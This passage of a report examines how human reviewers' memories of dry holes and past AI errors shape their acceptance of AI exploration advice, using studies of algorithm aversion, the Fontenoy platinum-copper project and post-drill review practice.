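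The drivers were making real decisions that their income depended on, and the memory that influenced them was tied to a location. A geologist who rejects an AI target because of a dry hole nearby would be doing much the same thing. The drivers were also influenced by other drivers, and explorers similarly notice when competitors give up licences in a basin.

The study doesn't establish that the drivers were wrong to ignore the recommendations. The platform designed these to make the whole system more efficient, so a driver who ignored one may have earned more by doing so. Liu and colleagues also measured conflict with past experience in general, which includes good memories of one place as well as bad memories of another. The study supports the narrower conclusion that experienced people weigh an AI's advice against what they remember of the specific place, and often follow their memory instead.

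Experience could also make people more likely to take the AI's advice. Drivers with more experience, and those who had seen good results from the algorithm, copied their peers less and followed its advice more. A geologist may have to wait years for one such result, which a driver can get within days.

Showing experts how an algorithm works may make them overrule it more often. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a company that owns several lifestyle brands, with employees who decided how much stock to send to each shop. They more often overruled an algorithm whose workings they could inspect than one they couldn't. They could look for flaws in the first, while they trusted the second partly because they knew that colleagues had developed and tested it. In exploration, an AI that lists its reasons might mention a seal across a fault and so remind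 the reviewer of a fault that leaked. Whether that improves the decision depends on how similar the two faults are.

### One bad result in a series of decisions

Exploration advice often concerns a strategy, such as a sequence of wells, and a good strategy can begin badly. Lee and Sinchaisri studied this problem in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, using a computer game in which players run a kitchen. Players assign chopping, cooking and plating to three virtual workers and try to complete their orders in as few steps as possible. The best cook leaves partway through.

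An AI that had analysed earlier games advised players to give two of the four cooking tasks to the server, who cooked slowly. Earlier players more often recommended giving the server only one. In the original experiment, which Bastani and colleagues ran with 1,011 people, 83% to 88% of players followed the human tip, but 24% to 48% followed the AI's. Yet 19% of those who received the AI's tip found the best possible solution by the last round, compared with fewer than 1% in the other groups.

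Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of 247 players who had received the AI's tip. Many ignored it at first because it seemed to make no sense. Others tried it and gave up. One player followed the tip in the first round after the cook left and needed 41 steps. The player decided it was bad advice, stopped following it and needed 38 steps in each of the three remaining rounds, although 34 were possible. The tip worked only if the player also rearranged the other tasks, which took practice.

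This is the hot stove effect described earlier in the report, applied to an adviser instead of a type of prospect. After one poor result, the player stopped trying the advice too early to learn that it was sound. Likewise, an AI may plan a series of holes and use the first to rule out a geological idea. If a reviewer cancels the rest because that hole was barren, the company has paid for information it never uses.

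### Accepting bad advice

Reviewers can make the opposite error and approve a poor target because an AI recommended it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this danger. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser by text message. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for, so they controlled whether it was right in each of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

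In the third experiment, the fifth question was one that each participant had already answered correctly, so giving in to the AI was always a mistake. Participants were, on average, 95% sure of their answer. The table shows how many of the 203 students who talked with the AI gave in.

| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
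| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The top row is good evidence that remembering an adviser's failures can improve decisions. Students who knew the AI had been wrong four times were much better at resisting its next piece of bad advice than those who had seen it succeed four times. Two-thirds of the second group gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

When people were not shown the correct answers, the AI's record made no significant difference. An earlier experiment with 128 students, who were also not shown the answers, found the same on questions they were unsure about. About nine in ten followed the AI's advice, whether it had been right every time, half the time or never. At the end, the students rated the always-correct AI as less error-prone than the other two, so some had apparently noticed the mistakes but not acted on them.

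Jones's students and Dietvorst's forecasters both relied less on their adviser after seeing it make errors. This protected the students, because their adviser was worse than having none, but it cost the forecasters money, because theirs was imperfect but better than they were. A reviewer who remembers an AI's failures can't tell from those failures alone which situation applies. The reviewer also needs a record of how they, or whoever would replace the AI, did on the same prospects.

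The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers, and all participants learned the correct answers. On the last question, an AI that had always been right persuaded people 90% of the time, while one that had been right half the time persuaded them 55% of the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues found that past errors hurt an AI's influence far more than a person's, as algorithm aversion predicts. But the AI that had been right half the time was still about as persuasive as a person who had never been wrong. People may react more strongly to an AI's errors than to a person's and still follow the AI too often.

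In the third experiment, the AI also persuaded more students when it could argue for its answer (42%) than when it only named one (17%). Reviewers may therefore approve more recommendations from an exploration AI that discusses prospects with them than from an equally accurate one that supplies a ranked list.

Good tools can also make people careless. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, cites 2022 work by Dell'Acqua in which workers often put in less effort as their AI tools improved, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". If an AI's recommendations have recently led to two discoveries, reviewers may check its next one less carefully than they should.

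It is hard to say whether people more often reject correct AI advice or follow incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with members of the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice, at a rate of about 45%, significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. That rate includes people who simply trusted their own answer, because the measure counts every failure to follow correct advice. The students in the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues were much more easily persuaded, probably because they had little confidence in their answers to the final question. In all four experiments, the adviser changed people's minds less often when they were surer at the start. A vivid memory of a dry hole could make a reviewer surer that a prospect will fail, and so harder to persuade.

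The same memory could make a reviewer too trusting when the AI advises against drilling. If an AI gives a low score to a prospect near a failed well, a reviewer who remembers the failure has little reason to question the score. None of these experiments tested advice that was consistent with a reviewer's memory of a failure.

### Do people turn to AI after their own mistakes?

There is little evidence that people turn to outside advice after their own errors, though a reviewer who backed several dry wells might reasonably conclude that it would help. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw only their own errors lowered their estimate of their own accuracy from 37% to 27% and still correctly expected the model to do better. However, they were not significantly more likely to bet on the model than people who had no practice.

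One reason may be that people believe they improve and algorithms don't. Participants rated themselves better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who thinks this way will treat a personal failure as a lesson and an AI's failure as a defect. The belief is fair for a statistical formula that never changes, but less fair for an exploration AI if its developers retrain it after each well. It also assumes that reviewers improve, which the survey of individual explorers in the previous section gives little reason to expect.

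People seem to notice other people's errors more readily than their own. Seeing errors in a stranger's forecasts significantly lowered participants' confidence in the stranger, whereas seeing their own errors had not significantly lowered their confidence in themselves. They still didn't switch to the model in significant numbers.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance to give AI credit. In the experiment, 157 people took part in a simulated session with a university adviser about choosing courses. For some, the adviser missed an invalid choice, and then either the adviser caught the mistake by checking a rule book or an AI caught it. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable.

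Without AI, the adviser's average trust rating was 85 out of 100 after a session with no error and 64 after a session with an error. When the adviser used AI to check the choices, the ratings were 83 and 67. The drop in trust did not differ significantly with and without AI, so the loss of trust came from the mistake itself and not from AI exposing it. Trust in the AI did not rise significantly after it caught the mistake.

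A project geologist in the same position might lose standing with a management committee after an AI catches the geologist's error, while the committee thinks no better of the AI. The geologist would then have a reason to hide the disagreement. The experiment didn't test how people react when an AI is wrong, because its AI was always right.

Some people turn to AI after struggling. One player in the kitchen game ignored the AI's tip for two rounds and needed 38 steps each time. The player wrote, "But then I had trouble, so I tried it." With the tip, the player finished each of the next two rounds in 34 steps, the fewest possible. The comments in Lee and Sinchaisri's study show that this happens but not how often. The player could also try the advice immediately and see the result within minutes.

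### Why drilling is a harder case

The most obvious difference between these experiments and exploration is how quickly people see results. Dietvorst's participants saw 15 results in a session of about 20 minutes. A geologist involved in three exploration wells a year would need five years to see as many. By then the company would probably have replaced the AI, so the early dry holes would be evidence about a tool it no longer uses.

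The stakes are also far larger in exploration. Participants could win or lose a few dollars at most, while a dry hole in the earlier examples cost $60 million. High stakes justify months of study, which should reduce careless acceptance of AI advice, but they also make failures more memorable and make people fear blame. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

Most participants decided alone, but exploration companies decide through committees. A committee may include people who never saw the failed well and can question its relevance, but it may also defer to the one member who was there. The ride-hailing drivers tended to copy one another when uncertain, which suggests that groups don't always average out their members' memories.

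The low success rate of exploration wells probably matters most. Every question in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had two possible answers, so an adviser who guessed would be wrong four times in a row only about 6% of the time. Students were right to distrust an AI with that record. But if an AI recommends prospects with a true 20% chance of success, four wells in a row will be dry 41% of the time.

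Suppose a company is 80% confident that its AI is good, meaning that 20% of the prospects it recommends succeed. If the AI is bad, 5% succeed. The chance of a dry hole is 80% with a good AI and 95% with a bad one, so one dry hole lowers the company's confidence only from 80% to 77%. Five in a row lower it to 63%. If the wells are in unrelated plays and nobody knows why they failed, it takes nine consecutive dry holes before the next recommendation's chance of success falls below the 12% needed to break even. A single discovery at the start would have raised the company's confidence to 94%. A reviewer who gives up on the AI after two or three unexplained dry holes is therefore reacting much too strongly.

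## When AI recommends ground where people have already failed

A reviewer who remembers a failed well near an AI's target may assume that the AI didn't account for it. But the well may already be in the AI's data and have lowered its estimate. If so, marking the prospect down again is a mistake, even if the reviewer remembers the well accurately. The memory improves the estimate only if it adds information that the model didn't use.

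### Counting one failure twice

In the earlier example of an untested play, one dry hole lowered the next prospect's PoS from 0.20 to 0.15. Suppose an AI has allowed for that well and reports 0.15, but a reviewer who remembers the well thinks the figure is too high. The reviewer repeats the calculation, starting from the AI's 0.375 chance that the play works:

(0.375 × 0.6) / (0.375 × 0.6 + 0.625) ≈ 0.265

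Multiplying the probability that the play works by the 0.4 chance that a prospect in a working play succeeds gives a PoS of 0.106. That would be correct after two dry holes, but the company has drilled only one.

With the figures used earlier, a PoS of 0.15 makes the prospect worth 0.15 × 440 − 0.85 × 60, or $15 million. At 0.106, which is below the 12% break-even chance, it appears to lose about $7 million, so the reviewer rejects it. Colleagues could easily miss the mistake because the well was dry, it tested the same play, and it did justify lowering the estimate once.

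The reviewer is right to intervene if the failures are missing from the AI's data. Suppose another company drilled two dry holes in the play and never published the results, but the reviewer was there. The AI's data include neither well, so it reports a PoS of 0.20, at which the prospect would be worth $40 million. The correct PoS is 0.106, and if this is the last prospect in the play, drilling it would lose $7 million on average. If only one dry hole were missing, the correct PoS would be 0.15. The reviewer would then be right to lower the estimate, but the prospect would still be worth drilling.

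Sometimes the reviewer can't tell which past failures the AI's estimate already includes. Suppose the AI gives a PoS of 0.15 after accounting for one dry hole, and the reviewer isn't sure whether that is the well they remember. The PoS is 0.15 if it is the same well and 0.106 if it is a different one. Rejecting the prospect makes sense only if the reviewer is more than about 68% sure that the wells are different.

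It is better to have the people who run the model check whether the failed well is in its data and, if so, retrain the model without it. If the estimated chance of success then rises from 0.15 to 0.20, the original estimate already reflected the failure in full. If it rises only from 0.18 to 0.20, the original estimate reflected part of the failure, and the reviewer should lower it to 0.15 instead of taking a full quarter off it.

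Retraining the model without the dry hole can miss the well's indirect influence. Geologists who knew about the failure may have redrawn maps or written pessimistic reports that the model was trained on. Removing the well from the training data would then barely change the estimate, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the failure had not influenced it.

### What a model learns from earlier explorers' choices

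An AI trained on data from every old drill hole can still reflect the preferences of the people who drilled them. The survey by Bennamoun points out that nobody can reliably label untested ground as barren. If developers label it barren anyway, the model learns where people have found ore, which depends partly on where they looked.

Suppose a region has 1,000 map squares of exposed rock and 1,000 where soil and sediment cover the rock. Each kind of ground contains ten deposits. Explorers have searched the exposed rock thoroughly and found eight of its deposits, but they have found only one of the deposits under cover.

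| | Exposed rock | Covered rock |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits present | 10 | 10 |
| Deposits found so far | 8 | 1 |
| Chance per square, according to the model | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a new deposit in each remaining square | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The model rates exposed rock as eight times more promising than covered rock, but a company looking for new deposits is more than four times as likely to find them in covered rock. A geologist with a long career on exposed rock would probably agree with the model, but that would add little confidence because both learned from the same discoveries.

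AI can correct another error, the hot stove effect, better than individual memory can. In the earlier example, 1,000 reviewers each covered an area where one prospect in five was a discovery, and 328 of them gave up after five dry holes. An AI that pooled the records of all the areas would learn from about 18,400 wells and 3,700 discoveries, and would correctly estimate the chance at one in five. The abandoned areas would barely distort this estimate because each contributes only five wells. But an AI that scored each area on its own record would rate those 328 areas at zero, just as their reviewers did.

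Pooling works in this example because the areas are alike. Real areas differ, so a reviewer may rightly object that what an AI learned from other basins doesn't apply to this one. But the reviewer's own opinion of the basin may rest on only a handful of wells.

Unreported failures bias a model's estimates of success upward. If 20 of 100 holes were discoveries but half of the 80 barren holes never reached the database, the recorded success rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%, instead of the actual 20%. A reviewer who knows of unreported failures has good reason to lower that model's estimates.

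Some developers try to avoid old drilling data by training on simulations. Fleet Space Technologies' *AI trained on ten million synthetic Earths outperforms conventional copper estimates* (2026) announces a test of such a model at Valeriano, a copper project owned by the mining company ATEX. Simulated ground has no gaps where explorers chose not to drill, but it depends on its designers' ideas of how deposits form, so a mistaken idea could affect all ten million examples. The claimed advantage is also for estimating copper at an existing project, not for finding a new deposit.

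### What an old barren hole may have missed

A hole that lacks the mineral its drillers wanted can still contain another. In *AI review uncovers historic copper mineralisation targets for Botswana Minerals*, Nkomfe (2026) reports that an AI review of old records found evidence of copper minerals in cores from holes drilled for uranium and diamonds. The AI connected evidence scattered across more than a gigabyte of reports, some over 50 years old. These holes had not failed as tests for copper, but the people who drilled them might remember them as failures.

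Similar material is now a common source of data for exploration AI. The Economist's *Miners look to AI as hunt for critical minerals heats up* describes KoBold Metals and the mining company Rio Tinto collecting geological data for their models, much of it from neglected archives. Rio Tinto also has rock cores in sheds around the world. *Digging for Green Tech* reports that KoBold looks for places that conventional methods overlooked or rejected. Where a place was rejected, the records from that time may be much of what the AI has to learn from, so it matters a great deal what the old drillers measured.

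The Fontenoy project in New South Wales shows how little people may learn from a record of failed drilling. Legacy Minerals, an Australian exploration company, owns the licence and explores the ground with Earth AI, a San Francisco company that uses AI to choose targets and drills them itself. According to the technical notes in Legacy Minerals' *Major 10,000m platinum-copper-gold drill campaign underway* (2025), one company drilled 16 cored holes there in 1970, and another later drilled 28 holes by a method that brings up broken chips of rock.

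Neither campaign was a proper test for platinum or palladium. Stockhead's *Legacy Minerals kicks off drilling at generative NSW assets* explains that earlier companies were looking for shallow nickel or for copper and gold. Legacy's list of the elements covered by the old laboratory tests does not include platinum or palladium, and the chip holes it lists were only 60 to 80 metres long. When Earth AI later drilled at Fontenoy, its best stretch of platinum-group metals began 298 metres down the hole, so a chip hole in the same place would have stopped more than 200 metres short.

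The records have other problems. Legacy couldn't find the survey files for the old holes' underground paths, so it projected the paths from the starting points, which it took from old maps with an accuracy of about 20 metres. It also doesn't know how suitable the laboratory methods were. A model would be wrong to treat these holes as evidence against platinum, and so would a reviewer who remembered only that earlier companies had drilled there and left.

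### Earth AI's find in New South Wales

In November 2026 Roman Teslyuk, who built Earth AI's model, announced a confirmed copper, gold and platinum system in New South Wales. It runs for more than three kilometres, and possibly up to eight, through ground that explorers first drilled in 1969 and dismissed as small and patchy. Forbes Australia reported the announcement, and the forum user yesthatjallen (2026) reposted part of the story as *Earth AI strikes copper and gold where explorers gave up*. The ground is almost certainly Fontenoy, because the metals, the eight-kilometre figure and the 1969 date of the earliest mapped holes all match.

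The earlier explorers had already found copper and gold, so the story is less of a reversal than the headline suggests. When Earth AI started work at Fontenoy, The Market Online reported that historical data showed a mineralised zone at least eight kilometres long. Legacy Minerals confirmed in October 2024 that old drilling had hit broad zones of gold and copper along that length. Bromby notes in *Legacy Minerals applies artificial intelligence to find nickel-copper-PGE targets in NSW* that one old hole had 79 metres of rock with 0.27% copper, starting almost at the surface.

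If "small and patchy" fairly summarizes the earlier explorers' view, they accepted that there was metal but doubted that enough of it lay in one continuous body. A reviewer who remembered their view would have reason to question the AI's estimate of size, but not to lower the chance of finding copper. To prove the earlier explorers wrong, Earth AI needs to show that the metal is continuous and rich enough to mine. Their view doesn't cover the platinum, because nobody had properly looked for it before.

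AI's contribution is also hard to judge. Earth AI hired a contractor to survey Fontenoy from the air, measuring how well the rock conducts electricity over an area of 12 by 3.5 kilometres. The consultancy SRK helped interpret the results. Legacy announced in 2025 that the new holes would test conductive zones from this survey and extend earlier finds. A conventional explorer with the same survey might have chosen many of the same places to drill.

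The survey also suggested that Earth AI's earlier holes had reached only the edge of the main conductive zone. Those holes had found metal, but the company responded to the partial miss by planning 17 new ones, some aimed at the untested part of the zone. In July 2025 it was still uncertain whether the new targets contained metal ore, because graphite and salty groundwater can conduct electricity as well as ore does.

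### A find is not yet a mine

Drillers can find mineralisation, meaning rock that contains more metal than usual, without finding a deposit worth mining. The best-known early hole at Fontenoy averaged 0.30 grams of platinum-group metals per tonne over 120 metres. A richer 10-metre stretch within it averaged 1.2 grams per tonne and held a third of the metal, so this hole, at least, was patchy. Stockhead reports a later result of 374.6 metres at just 0.1 grams per tonne.

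These lengths are distances along the hole, and may be greater than the thickness of the mineralised body. A hole that crosses a layer at 30 degrees travels through twice the layer's thickness, so 120 metres of core could come from a layer 60 metres thick. Legacy says it can't yet calculate true widths at Fontenoy.

Under the Australasian reporting code, a company can declare a mineral resource only if it has enough evidence to estimate the quantity and grade of the metal, and reasonable prospects of eventually extracting it at a profit. In July 2025 Legacy stated that the drilling completed by then had not been used to define a resource. A three-kilometre system may become a resource with more drilling, but its length alone does not show how much of it would be profitable to mine. As many as 99% of exploration projects never become mines, according to The Week's *How AI is helping companies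 find valuable mineral deposits*.

Company announcements can blur this difference. In November 2024, Earth AI (2024) said that Fontenoy could be the world's largest prospect for platinum-group metals because mineralisation extended across two square kilometres. Area is a poor measure of value when the rock contains so little metal. A month later, Earth AI (2024) announced a gold discovery at Willow Glen, also in New South Wales, after 650 metres of drilling produced seven samples containing gold. The company still had to map and drill further to learn what it had found.

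The share of targets that lead to discoveries can't be compared directly with the share of projects that become mines. A hole that finds some gold may count as a discovery, but turning it into a mine takes years of further drilling, permits and money. If a company said that 75% of its AI-chosen targets had led to discoveries, comparing that with the 1% of projects that become mines would not show that AI is 75 times better.

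Earth AI also has a financial reason to call a find a discovery. At its Cundumbul project, Kincora Copper owes Earth AI a royalty if Earth AI drills a new discovery, and nothing otherwise, according to The Assay's *Earth AI Begins Field Work at Kincora Copper's Cundumbul Project*. At Fontenoy, Earth AI had met the conditions for a 3% royalty on part of the licence by July 2025. But Earth AI pays for the drilling, and a royalty earns nothing unless someone builds a mine, so the company also has a strong reason to avoid poor targets.

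### Why published successes say little about AI

A company's announcements can give a misleading picture of its AI even if every find is genuine. Suppose that AI chooses 100 targets across the industry, 10 of them lead to finds, and companies announce only those. Readers will see ten successes and no failures, and they won't know whether geologists would have made five finds or twenty with the same money. Earth AI's map has 4,500 more targets. If only one in a hundred held anything of interest, drilling them all would still produce 45 finds to announce.

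Published cases also make past rejections seem mistaken more often than they were. When a company returns to ground that others abandoned and finds nothing, the result is unlikely to be published because everyone expected it. Estimating how often explorers give up too soon would require drilling abandoned prospects chosen at random.

Fontenoy could provide a fairer test because Legacy announced its plan for 17 holes before it had the results. Legacy is a listed company, and the reporting code calls for a representative account of both low and high grades. Anyone could count how many of the planned holes were drilled, how many found metal and how many found nothing. That count would be better evidence about the AI than the length of the system, though it would still need to be compared with results from holes that geologists chose from the same survey.

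Other companies have also announced targets before the results were known. Copper One Resources publicised its AI-designed hole in Nevada as drilling began, according to Mishra, so the result could not have influenced the decision to announce it. ExxonMobil's four AI-flagged opportunities off Guyana are also targets rather than discoveries, and only drilling can show whether the AI was right.

Four wells are too few to show much about whether the AI helped. If half of all comparable wells succeed, a company that used no AI would still make at least three discoveries in four wells 31% of the time. The Guyana case is more useful for showing how a reviewer could count the same failure twice. ExxonMobil trained the AI on data from its Stabroek Block, so a reviewer who remembers a dry hole there should check whether the AI's recommendations already reflect it before marking down any of the four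 wells.

A later success doesn't prove that an earlier rejection was wrong. Suppose a prospect has a 10% chance of success and the break-even chance is 12%, so a company sensibly doesn't drill it. If rising prices make a discovery worth $600 million instead of $440 million, the break-even chance falls to 60/660, or about 9%. Another company would then be right to drill the same prospect, even if nobody had learned anything new about the rock.

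The published accounts also leave out what the human reviewers thought before drilling, which matters most for the question of memory. Fontenoy's earlier explorers rejected the ground on their own evidence, decades before an AI recommended it. Nothing in the announcements suggests that anyone who approved the recent drilling had worked on the 1970 holes or had to set aside a painful memory. A relevant case would need a reviewer who remembered the failure, a record of the probability of success that the reviewer and the AI each gave before drilling, and a result that the company published whether or not it found anything.

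## Post-drill reviews and what companies learn from them

Oil companies already keep some of the records that such a case would need. Many hold a post-drill review to compare a well's result with its forecast and try to explain the difference. For a dry hole, the review should record the cause in writing. A geologist who was there may remember the well differently ten years later, but colleagues who weren't there and people training an AI can look up the recorded cause.

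### From a dry hole to a written cause

*Turning dry holes from disasters to exploration wisdom* sets out a decision tree for finding the cause of a dry hole. One well can pass through several targets, so reviewers answer yes-or-no questions about each target separately, starting with the easiest. They first check whether the well found reservoir rock, using rock fragments and instrument readings. If it didn't, they record a missing reservoir and stop. If it did, they look for traces of oil or gas from a source rock.

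If there are no traces of oil or gas, the reviewers check whether the trap exists and whether the area has source rock that became hot enough to produce them. If both are present, they record failed migration as the cause. If there are traces, oil or gas reached the rock, so the reviewers ask why it didn't stay. They check whether fluids can flow through the reservoir, whether the top seal holds, whether the trap exists and whether it formed in time. If none of these explains the failure, the remaining possibility is the lateral seal, a barrier at the side of the trap such as a fault. Reviewers usually identify this cause by elimination because wells rarely pass through the lateral seal.

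The paper applies the tree to Romney-1, a well that the American company Anadarko drilled in 2013–2014 in the Taranaki Basin, off New Zealand. Anadarko had named the source rock as the main risk because no well had reached that layer, and both targets turned out to be dry.

| | North Cape (main target) | Rakopi (deeper target) |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir rock | Present, about 61 metres of sandstone | Present, about 298 metres of sandstone |
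| Gas from source rock | No firm evidence | Present |
| Trap | Present | Present |
| Source rock | Present | Present |
| Recorded cause | Migration | Lateral seal, by elimination |

The source rock was present, so explorers should raise the source factor for neighbouring prospects. Someone who remembered only the forecast and the result would probably think the source rock had been missing. The North Cape target may have failed because volcanic rock beneath it blocked the oil and gas. If so, its failure matters less when assessing a prospect without such rock below it.

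The two causes are less certain than they look in the table. The North Cape sandstone contains many microscopic droplets of trapped oil, which suggest that oil once reached it, but the paper gives more weight to the lack of gas. At Rakopi, the well entered the target 111 metres below its highest point, so there could still be oil higher up if the lateral seal works. When a review identifies a cause by ruling out the others, a mistake in any earlier step can lead it to the wrong cause. The written record should state whether the reviewers observed the cause or inferred it, because a geologist may later remember an inference such as "the seal failed" as a fact.

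### What a regulator gains by pooling reviews

A single company has few dry holes in any one area, but Norway requires operators to report each exploration well on a standard form. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate used these reports to study wells from 2007–2016, with about 200 targets in the North Sea alone. Companies there most often blamed source or migration for failures, and the problem was usually migration.

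Pooled reviews can also show which causes of failure are rare. In a group of well-explored North Sea plays with 46 targets, no company blamed a dry target on missing reservoir rock. Laplace's formula would put the chance of finding reservoir rock there at about 98%, so an explorer who writes 90% out of habit is being too cautious.

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Analysing dry exploration wells* compares the cause found after drilling with the factor that companies had rated least likely beforehand. In the North Sea, source problems caused more of the dry targets than the forecasts had implied. A company can use such a comparison to see which factor it has been too confident about, even if no single well was memorable.

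However, the recorded causes depend on how people assign them. *Turning dry holes* cites an analysis by Mathieu of 94 dry targets in the British North Sea. According to GEO365, the British regulator studied 98 wells there with 24 companies. These are probably the same wells. The British causes look very different from the Norwegian ones when they are grouped the same way.

| Recorded cause | Norwegian North Sea, 2007–2016 | British North Sea, 2003–2013 |
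|---|---|---|
| Source or migration | 46% | 15% |
| Trap, including seals | 28% | 57% |
| Reservoir missing or poor | 26% | 28% |

Differences in geology between the two sides may explain much of this. But the figures agree on the reservoir, the easiest factor to check, and disagree on the factors that reviewers often have to infer. *Turning dry holes* criticises the British analysis for relying on expert judgement without a detailed method, and warns that wrongly assigned causes can lead a company to fix problems it doesn't have.

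The tree can undercount some failures because it records only one cause per target. The dome from the first section has chances of 0.8 for the trap, 0.7 for the reservoir, 0.6 for source and migration and 0.6 for the seal. If these are independent, the seal will have failed in about half of all dry holes on such prospects (a 0.4 chance of seal failure divided by a 0.8 chance of a dry hole). But the tree lists the top seal as the cause only if the reservoir was present and oil arrived, which happens in 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%, of all wells and 21% of the dry ones. The paper defends the rule on the grounds that single causes are easier to count and act on. A company can keep that benefit without losing the other information if it names one main cause and also records what the well revealed about every other factor.

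### Combining many wells

The cause recorded in a review explains the result of a single well, so a company has to combine many reviews to find out how good its forecasts are. *Performance Tracking* (Citron, 2020) describes the plots that companies use for this.

The oldest plot puts each discovery's forecast size on one axis and its actual size on the other, so perfect forecasts fall on the diagonal. Bond and colleagues plotted Norwegian licence applications this way and found that most forecasts were too high, many by a factor of ten and some by nearly a hundred. Geologists at the US Geological Survey made the first published plot of this kind, and their own forecasts were fairly accurate. It may have helped that they weren't trying to get a well approved.

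Companies can check their stated chances of success by keeping a running count of discoveries. After n wells with a chance of success p, a company should have about n × p discoveries, with a standard deviation of √(n × p × (1 − p)). For 25 wells at 20%, that is 5 discoveries with a standard deviation of 2, so a count from 1 to 9 is within two standard deviations and no cause for alarm. If the true success rate is 35%, the expected count moves outside two standard deviations only after about 29 wells. A geologist involved in three exploration wells a year would need almost ten years to see that many, while a company that drills 30 a year could notice the error within a year.

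The percentile histogram shows where each discovery fell within its own forecast range. If the forecasts are sound, a fifth of the discoveries should fall in each fifth of the range. A cluster at the low end means the estimates are too high, and clusters at both ends mean the ranges are too narrow. In Norway's results for 2007–2016, more than a third of discoveries fell below the P90–P10 range. Only 6% of oil discoveries fell above it, so the oil estimates were mainly too high. For gas, 16% fell above it instead of the expected 10%, so the ranges were also too narrow. The width of these ranges varies greatly between companies. Westwood Energy reports P10 values from 1.5 to 41.5 times the P90.

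These plots can stop a company from drawing too broad a lesson. Citron describes a large American company that found more than it had forecast between 2012 and 2016. Its review traced the whole error to one reservoir in one area. If management had told everyone to be more optimistic, the forecasts that were right would have become too high.

A forecast of total volume can also be accurate when the forecasts for individual prospects are poor. In Mexico, where companies found 89% of the volume they expected, Milkov checked how well they had ranked their prospects by size. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than random order, their rankings scored about 0.2.

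### The Amoco and BP record

The best-known case for reviews comes from Amoco, an American oil company that later merged with BP. Bond and colleagues retell its results over eight years, when it drilled at least 28 exploration wells a year. In each of the first three years, Amoco found less than the amount it had forecast an 80% chance of exceeding. If the forecasts had been sound, the chance of this happening three years in a row would have been 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the early forecasts were too optimistic.

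Management then offered staff a reward if the year's total fell between the P70 and P30 values of the combined forecast. Results stayed within this range in years 4 to 6. In year 7 the company found far more than it had forecast, and reviewers traced the error to 2 of that year's 48 wells. For both wells, the company had used the same faulty method to convert seismic echo times into depths. It corrected the method everywhere, and results were back within the range in year 8.

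The correction in year 7 is good evidence that a review can find and fix a specific fault, but it is much harder to credit reviews with the overall improvement. McMaster and Carragher, in *Fourteen Years of Risk Assessment at Amoco and BP*, report that both companies improved, although Amoco had a formal review team and tied pay to forecasts, while BP relied on peer review without the pay link. The share of commercially successful wells rose from under 20% to over 60%, but the share of high-risk wells fell from over 60% to under 10% at the same time. A company that stops drilling high-risk wells will have a higher success rate and steadier totals even if its judgement hasn't changed. The success chart also covers BP alone until 1990 and both companies afterwards, so the early and late figures describe different groups of wells.

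Better surveys may account for even more. *Role of 3-D seismic in exploration turnaround* (Aylor, 1998) reports that Amoco's success rate rose from 13% in 1991 to 44% in 1996, while the share of wells with three-dimensional seismic coverage rose from 1% to 65%. Over the whole period, 49% of wells with such coverage succeeded, compared with 14% of those with only two-dimensional surveys. If those two rates had stayed constant, the change in coverage alone would have raised the overall success rate from about 14% to 37%. This probably overstates the surveys' effect, since companies tend to pay for them where prospects look good, and Aylor notes that risk reviews sometimes led teams to order them. Amoco also cut the number of countries where it explored from 80 to 14. Aylor, who worked for Amoco, credits several changes together and says none would have been enough alone.

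The reward may have changed the forecasts as well as the judgement behind them. By definition, a perfectly calibrated company's results fall between P70 and P30 only 40% of the time. If those were also management's bounds, such a company would land inside them in at least four of the last five years only about 9% of the time. Amoco may have been lucky, or its staff may have widened their ranges to be safe. Aylor describes a different rule, under which a business unit received its bonus only if it found within 20% of the predicted amount, so wide ranges wouldn't help.

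Both rules penalised finding more than forecast as well as less, so staff who marked down every prospect because of an old dry hole could have lost their bonus. But the forecast covered only wells that the company drilled, so nobody lost a bonus for rejecting a good prospect.

### Who sees the results

Reviews can correct people's memories only if those people hear the results. Citron reports a 2015 survey in which 37 of 48 assurance teams said they regularly reviewed wells after drilling. About half of those 37 reported the compiled results to management every year, and 40% (about 15 teams, or fewer than a third of all those surveyed) shared them with exploration staff. *Turning dry holes* cites the same survey as finding that 60% of 37 teams held systematic reviews, so the exact share of teams holding reviews is uncertain.

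In a 2019 survey of 36 companies and government agencies, assurance teams still did not always share their comparisons of forecasts and results with technical staff, which Bond and colleagues consider the survey's most revealing result. Respondents listed post-drill reviews among the things that worked well, but said they needed more detail and better record keeping.

The staff who do not receive these results are the ones who estimate the next prospect. They will remember the wells that colleagues talk about, and in a small programme they have little other evidence to use. Westwood Energy points out that companies with few wells struggle to collect enough data for a meaningful comparison, and that the fall in exploration after the 2014 oil price crash made this worse.

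### Have forecasts improved?

Companies that publish their own records often report good calibration. *Post-Appraisal*, a conference abstract, mentions a leading company with a 20-year record of calibrated estimates of both the chance of a discovery and its size. But Milkov concludes from independent studies that explorers have not learned to forecast better in 30 years.

Milkov compares Norwegian, Dutch and Mexican wells that belonged to different companies drilling different rock, so the figures can't show whether anyone improved. The Norwegian size estimates described earlier are better evidence on that question, because they were too high by the same factor in two successive periods.

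Companies' accounts are an incomplete source because a company with an embarrassing record has little reason to publish it, though some companies have. *Measuring Exploration Performance and Improving Exploration Predictions* (Johns, Squire and Ryan, 1998) describes how the Australian company Santos began reviewing and tracking its forecasts in 1993. Milkov counts it among the papers that disclosed large gaps between forecasts and results.

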